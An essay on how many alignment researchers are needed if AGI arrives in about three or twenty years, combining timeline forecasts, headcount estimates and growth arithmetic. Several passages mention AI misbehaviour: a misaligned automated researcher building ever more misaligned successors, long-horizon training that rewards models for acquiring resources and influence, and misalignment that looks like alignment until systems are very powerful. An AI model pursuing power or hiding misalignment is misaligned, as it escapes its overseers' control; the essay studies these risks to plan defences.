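# How many alignment researchers are needed, and by when, if AGI is a few years or two decades away

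## The question, its terms and the range of forecasts

Alignment research is technical work on making AI systems reliably pursue the aims their developers intend. Most of the concern behind it is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled humans. Some forecasters expect AGI within about three years and others in twenty or more. If researchers must finish a fixed amount of alignment work before AGI arrives, a shorter time seems to call for more of them and an earlier start.

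Nobody has measured that fixed amount, so every headcount depends on an assumption about it. Defining a few terms makes the assumptions easier to see. The *window* is the number of years until AGI arrives. The short window is about three years and the long one about twenty. A *full-time equivalent* (FTE) is one person working full time, or several part-timers whose hours add up to one full-time job. A *researcher-year* is one researcher working full time for one year. *Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it, which may take months or many years.

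### The simplest sum

With those terms the basic relation is a division:

headcount (in FTE) = researcher-years required ÷ years available

Suppose alignment takes 6,000 researcher-years, a figure invented for illustration. Finishing in twenty years would take 300 researchers, and finishing in three would take 2,000. Whatever the total, the shorter deadline requires a little under seven times as many people (20 ÷ 3).

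Two thousand people would supply 6,000 researcher-years in three years only if they all started on the first day. If headcount instead grew linearly from almost nothing, the total would be half the final headcount times the length of the window, so the field would need 4,000 people by the end of the three years. There is also a *training lag*, the time between a person's decision to enter the field and their first useful independent work. A lag of eighteen months would hardly matter over twenty years, but it would use up half of a three-year window.

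Division also assumes that the work can be split among people. *Parallel work* can be split, with each person taking a piece. *Serial work* has steps that must follow one another, so it takes a minimum number of calendar years however many people join. For example, if an essential line of research needs five years of serial work, adding researchers will not finish it in three.

AI systems that could do alignment research would reduce the number of human researcher-years required, perhaps greatly, provided they were capable and trustworthy early enough in the time before AGI to help. If AGI is near, capable AI will also arrive soon, so even someone who doubts that AI will help needs to consider the possibility now.

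### Forecasts of different events

The length of the window depends on a forecast, and forecasters who seem to disagree about one date are often forecasting different events. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, separates several milestones. The earliest is the Automated Coder. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) places it at the point where an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The next is the Superhuman AI Researcher. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes a company that would rather fire all its human researchers and keep its automated ones than employ the best human team in the world without any AI. The last is Top-Expert-Dominating AI, or TED-AI, which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This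 is what the group means by "AGI" in its charts.

A company could automate all its coding while people still decided which experiments were worth running, a skill the forecasters call research taste. Once AI does the research as well, it can help build its successor, and the step from automated researcher to TED-AI may be short.

Other forecasters use different definitions. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. According to Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026), he has proposed testing whether a system trained only on what people knew up to 1911 can derive general relativity. The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, prefers to forecast "transformative AI", which he loosely defines as AI that is powerful enough to take over the world if it were misaligned and is doubling the rate of scientific and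 technological progress. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel of experts and of forecasters with strong track records. According to Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean comparison of forecasting groups, the panel's threshold is a system that beats a top-tenth professional at 90% of non-physical tasks, for no more than five times what a person costs.

These definitions explain little of the spread of dates. TED-AI requires at least as much ability as the Institute's AGI, though it has no price limit, and the AI Futures forecasters still expect it decades sooner than the Institute's experts expect AGI.

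### The case for a short window

Two AI Futures forecasters moved their median dates for the Automated Coder at least a year earlier between the start of 2026 and April. In April, Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the project, had a median of mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland had mid-2030.

In August AI Futures Project published a simple model that makes the reasoning easy to follow. Call the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers the *uplift*, U. The model assumes that U − 1 doubles at a steady rate, so the wait for the Automated Coder is:

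wait = doubling time × log₂[(U required − 1) ÷ (U today − 1)]

Kokotajlo put today's uplift at 2, the required uplift at 20 and the doubling time at five months. Uplift minus 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of spring 2028. That date depends heavily on uncertain inputs. Surveys of Anthropic's employees, corrected for an unusually strong model, imply a doubling time of about three and a half months, which would bring the date forward to late 2027. A study by the research group METR gave a range for today's uplift that topped out at 1.2, though its researchers thought their figures were too low. Starting from 1.2 would push the date back to spring 2029.

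METR then supplied the evidence that most changed the forecasters' views. Four of its researchers spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic and reported on 5 November that the company was making AI progress about twice as fast as in earlier years, though they would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. They guessed that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI had sped up progress 1.7-fold. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%.

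Five days after METR's report, they published new forecasts. They all now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, and they give TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. Their simpler extrapolations mostly give dates in the second half of 2027, with one in mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to the runs that match METR's speed-up, has a median of February 2027.

Anthropic redacted the most important evidence in METR's report as proprietary, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), so outsiders cannot check the central number. Lifland and colleagues wrote in haste and admit that their modelling may contain errors, though they doubt that any would overturn the conclusion. Lifland's own median for the Superhuman AI Researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027, largely because of METR's report, and could plausibly move again.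 The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who follows these forecasts closely, agrees that the date should move earlier, but not by as much. In *Quickly, There’s No Time* he puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under 50%".

The writer Ramez Naam raises a different sort of objection. Many of the short forecasts rely on METR's separate measurements of how long a task, in human working time, an AI system can complete. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares those measurements with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google actually use AI, and finds that real work is messier and the tasks that AI completes are much shorter. He reports that the length of task AI could handle inside OpenAI at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied. That is a serious problem for anyone extrapolating from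 benchmarks, but it does not settle the argument about Anthropic, the subject of METR's finding, because Anthropic has not released comparable data.

Hassabis, as well as the AI Futures Project, has given dates in the short window. In October he said that AGI was two to three years away, which means 2028 or 2029. He had told an interviewer in December 2025 that it could be five to ten years away, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026), and in May he suggested around 2030. He still lists continuous learning, memory and consistent reasoning as unsolved. He has also acknowledged that he uses some urgent language to make governments pay attention, so his dates are not purely forecasts.

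### The case for a long window

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel answered its questions between 20 April and 11 May 2026, and the median expert put AGI at 2050. The Institute said in its June summary that this median assumes AGI arrives before 2100, which the panel gave an 80% chance. Together, the two figures imply a roughly 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80%). Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, has a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work, a narrower event.

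Metaculus, a site that pools its users' predictions, falls in between. Ord reproduces a chart in which the site's average forecast of the time until AGI fell from about 50 years to about five over a five-year period. In late July 2026, the site's forecast dates were October 2032 for the "first general AI system" and August 2028 for a weaker version of general AI.

Ord's own forecast, from March 2026, has a median of 2038 for transformative AI and an 80% range of 3 to 100 years. The lower end of such a range conventionally marks a 10% chance, so he gives roughly a 10% chance of arrival within three years and a 50% chance of arrival after 2038. He argues that most people should have a similarly broad distribution, because well-informed experts disagree and many are unsure themselves. Kokotajlo, the best-known advocate of short timelines, had at that point a median of 2030 for TED-AI and an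 80% range from 2027 to some year after 2050.

Ord's forecast and the panel's both predate METR's report on Anthropic, and either might be different now. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against the previous eighteen months of AI progress. Superforecasters (people with unusually good records at predicting geopolitical events) and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, while company leaders had slightly overestimated it. This is a reason to move a date like 2050 earlier, but a weaker one than it looks, because eighteen months of steady improvement on tests is limited evidence of whether the last obstacles to AGI will take two years or twenty.

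So neither window can be ruled out. Three years from the end of 2026 is later than the dates the AI Futures forecasters think likely and about when Hassabis now expects AGI. Twenty years is later than Ord's median and earlier than the panel's. Hiring decisions must be made before the answer is known, and Ord advises preparing for the whole range.

### The usable window

Alignment research has to be finished some time before AGI arrives. A result published in the same month would come too late to protect anyone, because developers first need to test it on their own systems, see whether it works there, and build it into how they train the next model. In a piece published by Forethought, Ord makes a similar point about plans in general. He says that for many purposes they should produce results before AI becomes transformative, since anything completed later will probably be seriously disrupted.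 His example of a slow project is a book, which takes about five years from first plan to real influence. Alignment research can reach developers faster than that, especially when the researchers work for them, but it still takes some time.

The dangerous system may also come before AGI. Lifland and colleagues argue that companies are not on track to align a Superhuman AI Researcher, and that using a misaligned one to build better AI would leave people in an extremely bad position. This is because each generation of AI would then help build the next, and Mowshowitz says misalignment would probably grow over successive cycles. If that is right, alignment methods have to be in place when AI takes over AI research, and a deadline based on the arrival of TED-AI is too late by the time between the two events.

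Nobody knows how long a takeoff, the period from the Automated Coder to TED-AI, would last. In the August forecasts from AI Futures Project, Brendan Halstead adjusted his simulated takeoffs by hand. He gave each simulation a 25% chance of a six-month minimum, because real AI research probably contains serial steps that the model leaves out. He also drew a maximum length at random from two years, five years, ten years and no limit, because the model ignores the automation of hardware. These adjustments suggest he thinks a takeoff could take months or years. A slow takeoff would leave some time for alignment work, with help from AI labour, after AI had taken over most research, while a fast one would leave almost none.

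The effect on headcount is greater for short windows than for long ones. The table keeps the invented requirement of 6,000 researcher-years and subtracts an assumed number of years from the end of each window to allow for adoption and for dangerous systems that arrive before AGI.

| Years lost before AGI | Headcount, three-year window | Headcount, twenty-year window |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 300 |
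| 1 | 3,000 | 316 |
| 2 | 6,000 | 333 |

Losing two years triples the requirement if the window is three years and raises it by about a tenth if the window is twenty. For this calculation, someone planning for three years therefore needs to specify which event they mean by AGI, while someone planning for twenty can leave it vague. In the three-year case, the choice between an automated researcher and a TED-AI may change the answer more than any plausible error in the estimate of how much work there is to do.

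A deliberate delay would reduce the number of researchers needed by giving them more time. The August forecasts assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, and the November ones assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, so neither allows for a pause by companies or governments. With one year already lost to adoption, a one-year pause during which alignment researchers kept working would cut the headcount from 3,000 to 2,000 in the short window and by 16 in the long window.

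## How many alignment researchers there are and what their years add up to

The most detailed public headcount, from September 2025, covers technical AI safety, which is somewhat broader than alignment research because it includes testing models for dangerous abilities and protecting them from attack. The analyst listed 70 organisations and estimated that those still active had about 600 full-time equivalents. In 2022 the same analyst had estimated about 300. An exponential curve fitted to the 2025 headcount's yearly totals since 2010 rises by 21% a year.

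He also found about 500 FTEs in policy, governance and advocacy. *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, a guide from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, cites the combined total of 1,100. Only the 600 technical FTEs are likely to be doing alignment research, so 600 is the natural starting point for estimating how many researcher-years the field will supply.

### How reliable the 600 is

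The analyst found the organisations through Google and an AI search tool, Gemini Deep Research, and then went through their websites. He checked each one's team page, LinkedIn, and its publications and who had worked on them, then made what he calls an intuitive guess at the number of full-time equivalents (FTEs). He put 50 FTEs at the UK's AI Security Institute, 40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. Apart Research appears on the list twice by mistake, once with 10 people and once with 40, which shows how much two guesses about the same organisation can differ.

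A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, an academic group on the list, objected that the figure counts only people at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations. The researcher said it leaves out many academics who work on safety without using the label, as well as many Chinese groups. The list gave the centre 10 FTEs, whereas the researcher would have estimated 18. The analyst accepted the main point. His method also misses people who divide their time, such as someone who spends half the week developing alignment methods and the other half running ordinary benchmarks. That gap is probably largest in the big AI companies, where outsiders cannot easily see who does what.

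Other errors make the count too high, because it includes staff at safety organisations who don't do safety research and researchers whose safety work isn't alignment. Three organisations that mainly test models (the AI Security Institute, METR and Apollo Research) account for 100 of the FTEs. Excluding these three, the security groups and one forecasting group leaves a little under 500. This lower figure is also rough, because some of the people excluded do work on alignment.

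### How reliable the 21% is

The growth rate is less reliable than the headcount. The analyst knew each organisation's approximate size in 2025 but not in earlier years, so he assumed each had always been that size. Google DeepMind, founded in 2010, has 30 safety researchers in his data, so he counted 30 there in 2010 as well. This method gives a total of about 50 FTEs for 2015. Someone who was around at the time thought at most 30 people were then doing research on existential risk from AI, and the analyst agreed that 50 was too high.

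Inflating the early years makes growth look slower. Growth from 50 people in 2015 to 600 in 2025 works out to 28% a year, or 35% if the 2015 number was 30. The 21% figure comes from a curve fitted to the whole period since 2010, so it includes the years with the most inflated counts.

The method also leaves out hiring at existing organisations. It treats each organisation as having been the same size since its first day, so the total can rise only when a new one opens. The 21% therefore describes how fast people have been starting organisations, weighted by their later size. A company that tripled its alignment team between 2022 and 2025 would add nothing to the measured growth in those three years.

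In his 2022 count, the analyst instead assumed that each organisation had grown in a straight line from almost nothing to its size at the time. This suits most organisations better but fits badly when one grows quickly and then stops. It gave a growth rate of 28% a year. Extending the 2022 figures on that basis gives 484 researchers in 2025, about 20% fewer than the 600 he counted that year.

The 2022 list had only 20 technical organisations, but about 40 of those on the 2025 list already existed by 2022. Much of the apparent growth must therefore come from a better search, so it is not good evidence that the field outgrew its trend. Another reader noticed that the analyst had revised his past figures only upwards, and suggested that the current figure might also be 50–100% too low, which would mean 900 to 1,200 FTEs. The analyst replied that he had added organisations and changed his assumption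 about their past sizes. The changed assumption has no bearing on how many people he is missing today, but adding missed organisations is the pattern that worried the reader.

### Other counts

For *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, a Bloomberg column from March, Olson (2026) asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, to estimate the AI companies' staff numbers, which they had refused to give her. *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, Mint's reprint of the column, reports that Glass.ai identified 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, a little over 3% of their more than 11,000 employees. Anthropic had 119 of the 373.

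The September 2025 count found 85 people in total at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and did not list xAI. Glass.ai's figure of 373 is higher probably mostly because it used a broader definition. Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles for anyone doing safety-related work, including security and preventing chatbots from sending users into psychosis. It also counted participants in bug bounties (payments for finding flaws) and fellows on temporary contracts. Replacing the 85 with the 373 would raise the field's total from 600 to about 890, but some of the extra people do not work on alignment.

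OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said the estimates were too low, but none of them gave a larger number. Anthropic said that safety was part of the work of all its key teams, so counting safety staff missed many people whose job was to reduce the risks from advanced AI. This is plausible, since an engineer who trains models may spend much of the day on alignment without having the word in their job title. But the companies also have an obvious interest in a higher count.

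Some estimates are much higher. 80,000 Hours thinks 1,100 is probably an undercount, for the same reason as the academic critic. It estimates that a few thousand people work on major AI risks, though not all of them focus on AI systems that seek power, the risk closest to alignment. *How AI could create the world’s biggest problems*, also from 80,000 Hours, gives a few thousand for everyone focused on the most important challenges from AI. Todd is "pretty confident", from his knowledge of the organisations, that the number working on misalignment is in the thousands rather than the tens of thousands. He says 80,000 Hours had commissioned newer figures from a superforecaster, but they were unpublished when he wrote.

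These higher figures may well be closer to the truth for the broad field. They are harder to use because none comes with a list of organisations that others could check, and it is unclear how many of the people do technical work. They also make growth hard to judge. 80,000 Hours' own estimate for 2022 was about 300 people. Reaching even 2,000 four years later would take growth of about 60% a year, and some of that growth must come from counting more kinds of people.

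Estimates differed at least as much in 2022. When the analyst estimated 300 technical researchers, others estimated 100 to 200, and one estimate of everyone working to reduce existential risk from AI had a 90% range of 100 to 1,500. In April 2026, someone collected all the published material they could find on hiring in AI safety and still had no reasonably reliable headcount for the year. So 600 remains the best documented figure. For alignment research alone, about 500 to 1,200 seems reasonable.

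### Growth in capabilities staff

Capabilities research, the work of making AI more powerful, seems to be growing faster. One reader of the 2025 count pointed out that OpenAI had grown from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000, that Anthropic and DeepMind had more than tripled, and that the number of machine-learning papers had been doubling roughly every two years (about 41% a year). The reader guessed that capabilities staff were growing at 30–40% a year.

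That comparison is loose because OpenAI's 3,000 employees include salespeople and lawyers, and the number of papers may not track the number of researchers. But if capabilities staff did grow at 35% a year while alignment staff grew at 21%, the number of alignment researchers per capabilities researcher would fall by 28% in three years and by almost 90% in twenty.

Whether this matters depends on what creates the need for alignment work. If alignment is one fixed problem, the number of capabilities researchers affects only how soon AGI arrives. If each new kind of model brings new alignment problems, an alignment field that grows more slowly than the capabilities field will fall behind, even as it adds people every year.

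### Adding up the researcher-years

Suppose the field has N researchers today and grows at a steady rate. After t years it has N × e^(gt) researchers, where g = ln(1 + annual growth). At 21% growth, g is ln(1.21), or about 0.191. Adding up the headcount continuously over a window of T years (integrating it from 0 to T) gives the total supply of work:

researcher-years = N × (e^(gT) − 1) ÷ g

With N = 600 and a three-year window, e^(gT) is 1.21³, or about 1.77. The total is 600 × 0.77 ÷ 0.191, or about 2,400 researcher-years. Adding up yearly headcounts gives a rough check. The field would have 600, 726 and 878 people at the start of each year, which add up to about 2,200, and 726, 878 and 1,063 at the end of each year, which add up to about 2,700. The total must lie between these sums.

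Over twenty years, e^(gT) is 1.21²⁰, or about 45.3, and the total is about 139,000 researcher-years. With no growth, the field would supply 1,800 researcher-years in three years and 12,000 in twenty. Growth therefore adds about a third to the three-year total and multiplies the twenty-year total by almost twelve.

The table shows the same calculation for other growth rates. The results are illustrations rather than forecasts, and all assume that the field starts with 600 researchers and grows steadily.

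| Annual growth | Headcount after 3 years | Researcher-years in 3 years | Headcount after 20 years | Researcher-years in 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 600 | 1,800 | 600 | 12,000 |
| 10% | 800 | 2,100 | 4,000 | 36,000 |
| 21% | 1,060 | 2,400 | 27,000 | 139,000 |
| 28% | 1,260 | 2,700 | 84,000 | 336,000 |
| 40% | 1,650 | 3,100 | 502,000 | 1,490,000 |

Over a three-year window, the growth rate makes little difference. Even if the field grew 40% a year, it would do only 1.7 times as much work as it would with no growth. The starting headcount matters more, because doubling it doubles the total. At 21% growth a year, a field that starts with 1,200 alignment researchers would supply about 4,900 researcher-years in three years, while one that starts with a little under 500 would supply about 1,900. Someone planning for a short window would therefore learn more from an accurate list of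 who works in the field today than from a better estimate of the growth rate.

The figure of 600 researchers is also more than a year old. If the field has kept growing at 21% a year, it will have about 760 at the end of 2026. Every total in the table should then be about 27% higher, which would make the three-year supply roughly 3,100 researcher-years.

A field that starts with 600 researchers and grows at 21% a year would meet the invented requirement of 6,000 researcher-years in about five and a half years. Meeting it in three years would take 2,000 researchers if they all started at once, but a field starting with 600 would have to roughly double every year and finish with about 4,700.

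### Why the twenty-year total is fragile

The bottom row of the table is implausible. A small field could plausibly grow by 40% a year for a year or two, but twenty years of such growth would produce about 500,000 alignment researchers, some 45 times the entire staff of the four companies in Glass.ai's estimate. The 21% row looks more plausible, but it would also require sustained hiring on a scale the field has never attempted. After departures, the field would gain 126 people in the first year and about 4,700 in the twentieth.

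If the field grows 21% a year, half of the 139,000 researcher-years would come in the last three and a half years of the 20-year period. Many of the people who would do that work are still at school, and some have not started school yet.

A long window offers less protection against late disruption if the field is growing. With a constant headcount, losing the last two of twenty years removes a tenth of the work. With growth of 21% a year, it cuts the total from 139,000 to 94,000 researcher-years, or by about a third, because the field would be at its largest just as AI systems became dangerous or took over the research. Even with twenty years to go, a planner counting on growth therefore needs a more precise deadline than one who assumes a constant headcount.

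A research field can grow exponentially at first, because each researcher can supervise newcomers and each good result attracts students and funders. Growth eventually slows as the field runs short of something, such as money, supervisors, jobs or promising problems, and the curve of headcount over time flattens into an S shape.

If the field grew 21% a year up to a ceiling of 10,000 researchers, it would reach the ceiling after 14.8 years, having supplied about 49,000 researcher-years. The remaining 5.2 years would add 52,000, for a twenty-year total of about 102,000. If the ceiling were 3,000, the field would reach it in the ninth year and the twenty-year total would be about 47,000.

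These sums are generous, because they let the field grow at full speed until the day it hits the ceiling. In the usual model of an S-shaped curve (logistic growth), growth slows steadily as the headcount gets closer to the ceiling. If K is the ceiling, the total becomes:

researcher-years = (K ÷ g) × ln[1 + (N ÷ K) × (e^(gT) − 1)]

With a ceiling of K = 10,000 researchers, the field would supply about 68,000 researcher-years over twenty years, half of what it would with uninterrupted growth. Over three years it would supply just under 2,400, almost the same as with uninterrupted growth, because the field would still be far below the ceiling.

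It is too early to say whether the field's growth is already slowing. One reader of the 2025 graphs thought the last point made them look more like an S-curve than an exponential. The analyst replied that the year still had over three months to run, so the graphs were missing organisations that opened later in 2025. He found that an exponential curve fitted the technical headcount best, while a straight line fitted the policy headcount well. But the 2022 and 2025 headcounts used different methods, so they cannot rule out straight-line growth in technical safety too. If the field kept adding 100 technical researchers a year, as it did between those counts, it would have 2,600 after twenty years and would have supplied 32,000 researcher-years over that time.

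Money could limit the number of alignment researchers. A single funder, Coefficient Giving, probably provides well over half of the philanthropic money for AI safety, so a change in its budget or priorities would affect much of the field outside the companies. A shortage of applicants looks less likely to be the limit, since research fellowships alone expected at least 2,000 graduates in 2026. The companies could afford to hire far more people, but their priorities can change too. OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in 2023 and promised it 20% of the company's computing power, but Mint reports that the team was gone within a year. The 2025 list gives 2024 as the closing date for two of its oldest organisations, the Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, although the second continued as an advocacy group.

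On the other hand, a ceiling of 10,000 may be too low. According to 80,000 Hours, one environmental charity, the Nature Conservancy, has 3,000 to 4,000 employees, so 10,000 people worldwide would not be many for a problem that governments and companies took seriously. Twenty more years of increasingly capable AI might persuade them to take alignment seriously. But a field that large would depend on decisions that nobody has made yet, whereas most of the researcher-years in a three-year window will come from people who already work on AI safety.

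## How much work alignment might take

Nobody has a good way to measure in advance how many researcher-years alignment will take. People have instead placed alignment on a scale of difficulty, guessed what fraction of the work is finished, or compared it with large past projects. Their answers range from almost nothing to several million researcher-years, and some doubt that any amount would be enough.

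### A scale from trivial to impossible

In 2023 Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, posted a graph of opinions about how hard alignment will be. Its horizontal axis is labelled, from easiest to hardest, trivial, steam engine, Apollo, P versus NP, and impossible. Apollo is the American programme that landed people on the Moon. P versus NP is an open question in mathematics, roughly whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answer it can quickly check. Anthropic's curve is highest between steam engine and Apollo, with a second, lower peak near impossible.

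The graph builds on Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), which describes three scenarios. In the optimistic one, existing methods, such as training models on people's ratings of their answers, are already largely sufficient, so extra alignment researchers would add little. In the intermediate one, alignment takes substantial scientific and engineering effort but can succeed. In the pessimistic one, people cannot control a system much more capable than themselves. No number of researchers would then be enough, and Anthropic sees its job as gathering evidence of the danger and warning others.

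Headcount therefore matters most in the intermediate scenario. But it is hard to tell which scenario is true because, as Anthropic warned, the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until someone builds very powerful AI.

Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, made a similar point in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). He thinks most current models are pretty well aligned. If the only work left were to train away bad behaviour that people can easily detect, he would rate the difficulty of alignment as "trivial" or "steam engine". But he thinks "Apollo" is still very possible, and he is only somewhat sceptical that alignment is as hard as "P versus NP".

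His reason is that researchers have not yet faced the hard parts. They can still check what a model did by reading a transcript, but this will stop working once models do things too complex for people to follow. Companies have also done little training on long real-world tasks, such as running a business, which reward a model for acquiring resources and influence. Hubinger considers such training the most worrying source of misalignment, and at the start of 2024 he gave it a 20–25% chance of being catastrophic. If he is right, nobody can estimate the remaining work by extrapolating from progress so far, because that progress was on the easier problems.

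*If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* (2025) argues that attempts to align AI could end in disaster even if the problem is at the easy end of the scale. Thomas Savery patented a steam pump in 1698, and in 1769 Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built the first steam-powered vehicle. It had no brakes, which no earlier steam device had needed, and Cugnot allegedly drove it into a wall. Later engineers could add brakes, but the developers of a superintelligent AI might not get a second attempt.

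One reader replied that the scale measures only total effort, so person-hours could replace the labels. Another thought that the need to get alignment right the first time should already count towards its place on the scale. The second reading is more useful for estimating headcount. Steam engineers learned a great deal from exploding boilers, but alignment researchers will have to learn comparable lessons before anything fails, which takes researcher-years.

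### Putting numbers on the labels

*How hard a problem is alignment* (2026), an essay by someone who has followed the field since 2009, tries to convert Olah's labels into person-years. For steam engines it counts only the safety work, since early engines ran quite well but often exploded. This comes to 15,000–30,000 person-years between about 1700 and 1900, including the development of thermodynamics and decades of boiler inspections. Apollo comes to about 3.5 million, including the rocketry that led up to it.

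Mathematicians have spent only about 3,000–6,000 person-years on P versus NP in 55 years. The essay's guess is that a solution will take 6,000–60,000 in total, about as much as steam engine safety and far less than Apollo. P versus NP is at the harder end of the scale because it seems to need new ideas that few people are equipped to look for, not because it needs more labour. If alignment is like that, having more time before AGI would help far more than having more researchers.

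These numbers are very rough. The essay's author got the historical ones by asking Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for quick estimates, and asked Claude and ChatGPT how much alignment work people have done since 2001. When both models searched for further sources, Claude's two ranges fell between 4,500 and 12,000 person-years and ChatGPT's between 9,000 and 26,000. The author found no clear reason for the difference and settled on 3,600 to 27,000, with a midpoint of about 10,000.

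The September 2025 headcount of 600 suggests a total lower than the essay's 27,000 researcher-years. If the field had grown at 21% a year since 2010, it would have done about 3,000 researcher-years of work by then, and that growth curve already overstates the number of researchers in the early years. The essay's total should be higher because it counts more kinds of people, including anyone who spends over a quarter of their time on safety. But for the total to reach 27,000, people missing from the headcount would have to have done eight times as much work as the people on it, which seems too much.

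The author then looks at how far steam safety and rocketry had got after the same amount of work, 10,000 person-years. Steam safety reached that total around 1880–1890, when engineers had nearly finished making steam engines safe. Rocketry reached it around 1950, when American engineers had fired most of the V-2 missiles captured from Germany and were designing a better one. The author thinks alignment is less finished than steam safety was at that point, but further along than rocketry was.

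### If alignment is a tenth finished

The author's gut feeling is that alignment is about 10% finished, or perhaps 20% if we leave out the detailed, less conceptual work that AI might take over. If the field has done 10,000 person-years of work so far, those percentages imply a total of 50,000–100,000. If it has done only 3,000, they imply 15,000–30,000, which matches the essay's estimate for steam engine safety. Much of the apparent gap between alignment and steam engines therefore depends on how one counts past alignment work.

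Measuring progress as a percentage avoids this problem. If a field has long grown steadily at 21% a year, the total work it has done also grows at about 21% a year, whatever its size. In three years the total would be 1.77 times what it is now, so alignment would go from 10% to 18% finished, or from 20% to 35%. Finishing would take about twelve years from 10% and eight and a half from 20%. On these guesses, the field would fall well short in three years but finish well within twenty, provided it kept growing. If it stayed at its current size, it would need 21 years from 20% and 47 years from 10%.

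The essay makes a similar calculation for five years. At 20% growth, alignment would be 25% or 50% finished. Raising growth to 50% a year would multiply the headcount by more than seven but the total work by only four, because most of the new people would arrive near the end. Alignment would then be 40% or 80% finished.

One reader objected that better tools and faster communication make a researcher-year more productive now than in the nineteenth century. The author agreed, but replied that the 10% guess already includes these advantages because it rests mostly on progress in the past five years. A bigger problem is that the percentage may refer to ideas rather than labour. Steam safety and Apollo both needed a great deal of painstaking work near the end, and the author expects the same of alignment, so a field that has found a tenth of the ideas may have done much less than a tenth of the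 work.

### Tens of thousands of researchers for decades

Some people think alignment needs a far larger field. Around 2022, one advocate of expanding it estimated that about 150 people were doing technical alignment research full-time. The advocate argued that a significant scientific breakthrough usually takes thousands to tens of thousands of scientists several decades, so alignment probably needs tens of thousands of people for a similar time. On this view, pessimism was premature because so few people had tried, and 20,000 researchers might solve a problem that 150 had not.

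Even at the low end, 20,000 people for twenty years would be 400,000 researcher-years. The advocate gave no data for the claim about breakthroughs, which seems to compare whole scientific fields with single discoveries. One of the advocate's examples is Wilbur Wright, who thought powered flight was fifty years off two years before he helped to build an aeroplane. This shows how badly experts can misjudge progress, but it also counts against the claim, because a tiny team solved a famous problem.

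Other people objected to the timing. One expected AGI in perhaps five to ten years and saw no way to recruit so many scientists before then. Another pointed out that even if tens of thousands of people were working on alignment by the early 2030s, they might not have decades left to finish. The arithmetic supports both objections. Alignment looks close to hopeless on a short timeline, even if the argument makes it look tractable on a long one. Doing 400,000 researcher-years of work in three years would take about 133,000 people, more than 200 times the 2025 headcount. If the field grew at 21% a year from 600 people, it would need about 25 years to do that much work.

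One critic also doubted that anyone knew how to put 10,000 people to work on alignment. Companies usually give a hard technical problem to their best people rather than to 10,000, and the critic thought most newcomers to alignment were confused about what the problem was. The advocate answered that the 10,000 would work in hundreds of separate organisations, but accepted that the field could not yet absorb them.

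The analyst who counted the 600 is less demanding. He concluded from past technical projects that a few thousand talented, focused people can make progress on a major problem. He got the staff numbers from ChatGPT and acknowledged that the result depends heavily on which projects are chosen, since Apollo took about 400,000 people and the law of gravitation took one. His conclusion also doesn't specify how much work is needed, because 3,000 people would do 9,000 researcher-years of work in three years and 60,000 in twenty.

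### The Manhattan Project as a three-year crash programme

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is the best precedent for finishing a large technical project quickly. The first successful test came in July 1945, 31 months after President Roosevelt gave final approval in December 1942, according to *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (Stine, 2009), a comparison written for the US Congress.

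The historian Alex Wellerstein (2013) used personnel records in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* and found that the project's employment went from almost nothing to a peak of 125,310 in 22 months. He estimates that, because of high turnover, about 485,000 people had worked on the project by August 1945. Among construction workers at Hanford, the site that made plutonium, turnover averaged 20% a month.

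Very few of these people were doing research. Most built or ran the factories that produced the bomb's fuel. Wellerstein estimates that the operations that included Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, had at most a couple of thousand people, or under 2% of the peak. The National Park Service mentions only "hundreds of scientists and engineers" on the scientific side of the project, and even that includes people who contributed to nuclear research more generally.

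Two thousand people working for 31 months would supply about 5,200 person-years. The real figure for Los Alamos must be lower, since the laboratory did not start at full size and not everyone there was a scientist, but this leaves out research at universities and companies. The research behind the bomb may therefore have taken a few thousand researcher-years, a similar order of magnitude to what the alignment field could supply in three years. The often-quoted figure of 125,000 is a poor guide to how many alignment researchers are needed, because alignment has no equivalent of the fuel factories.

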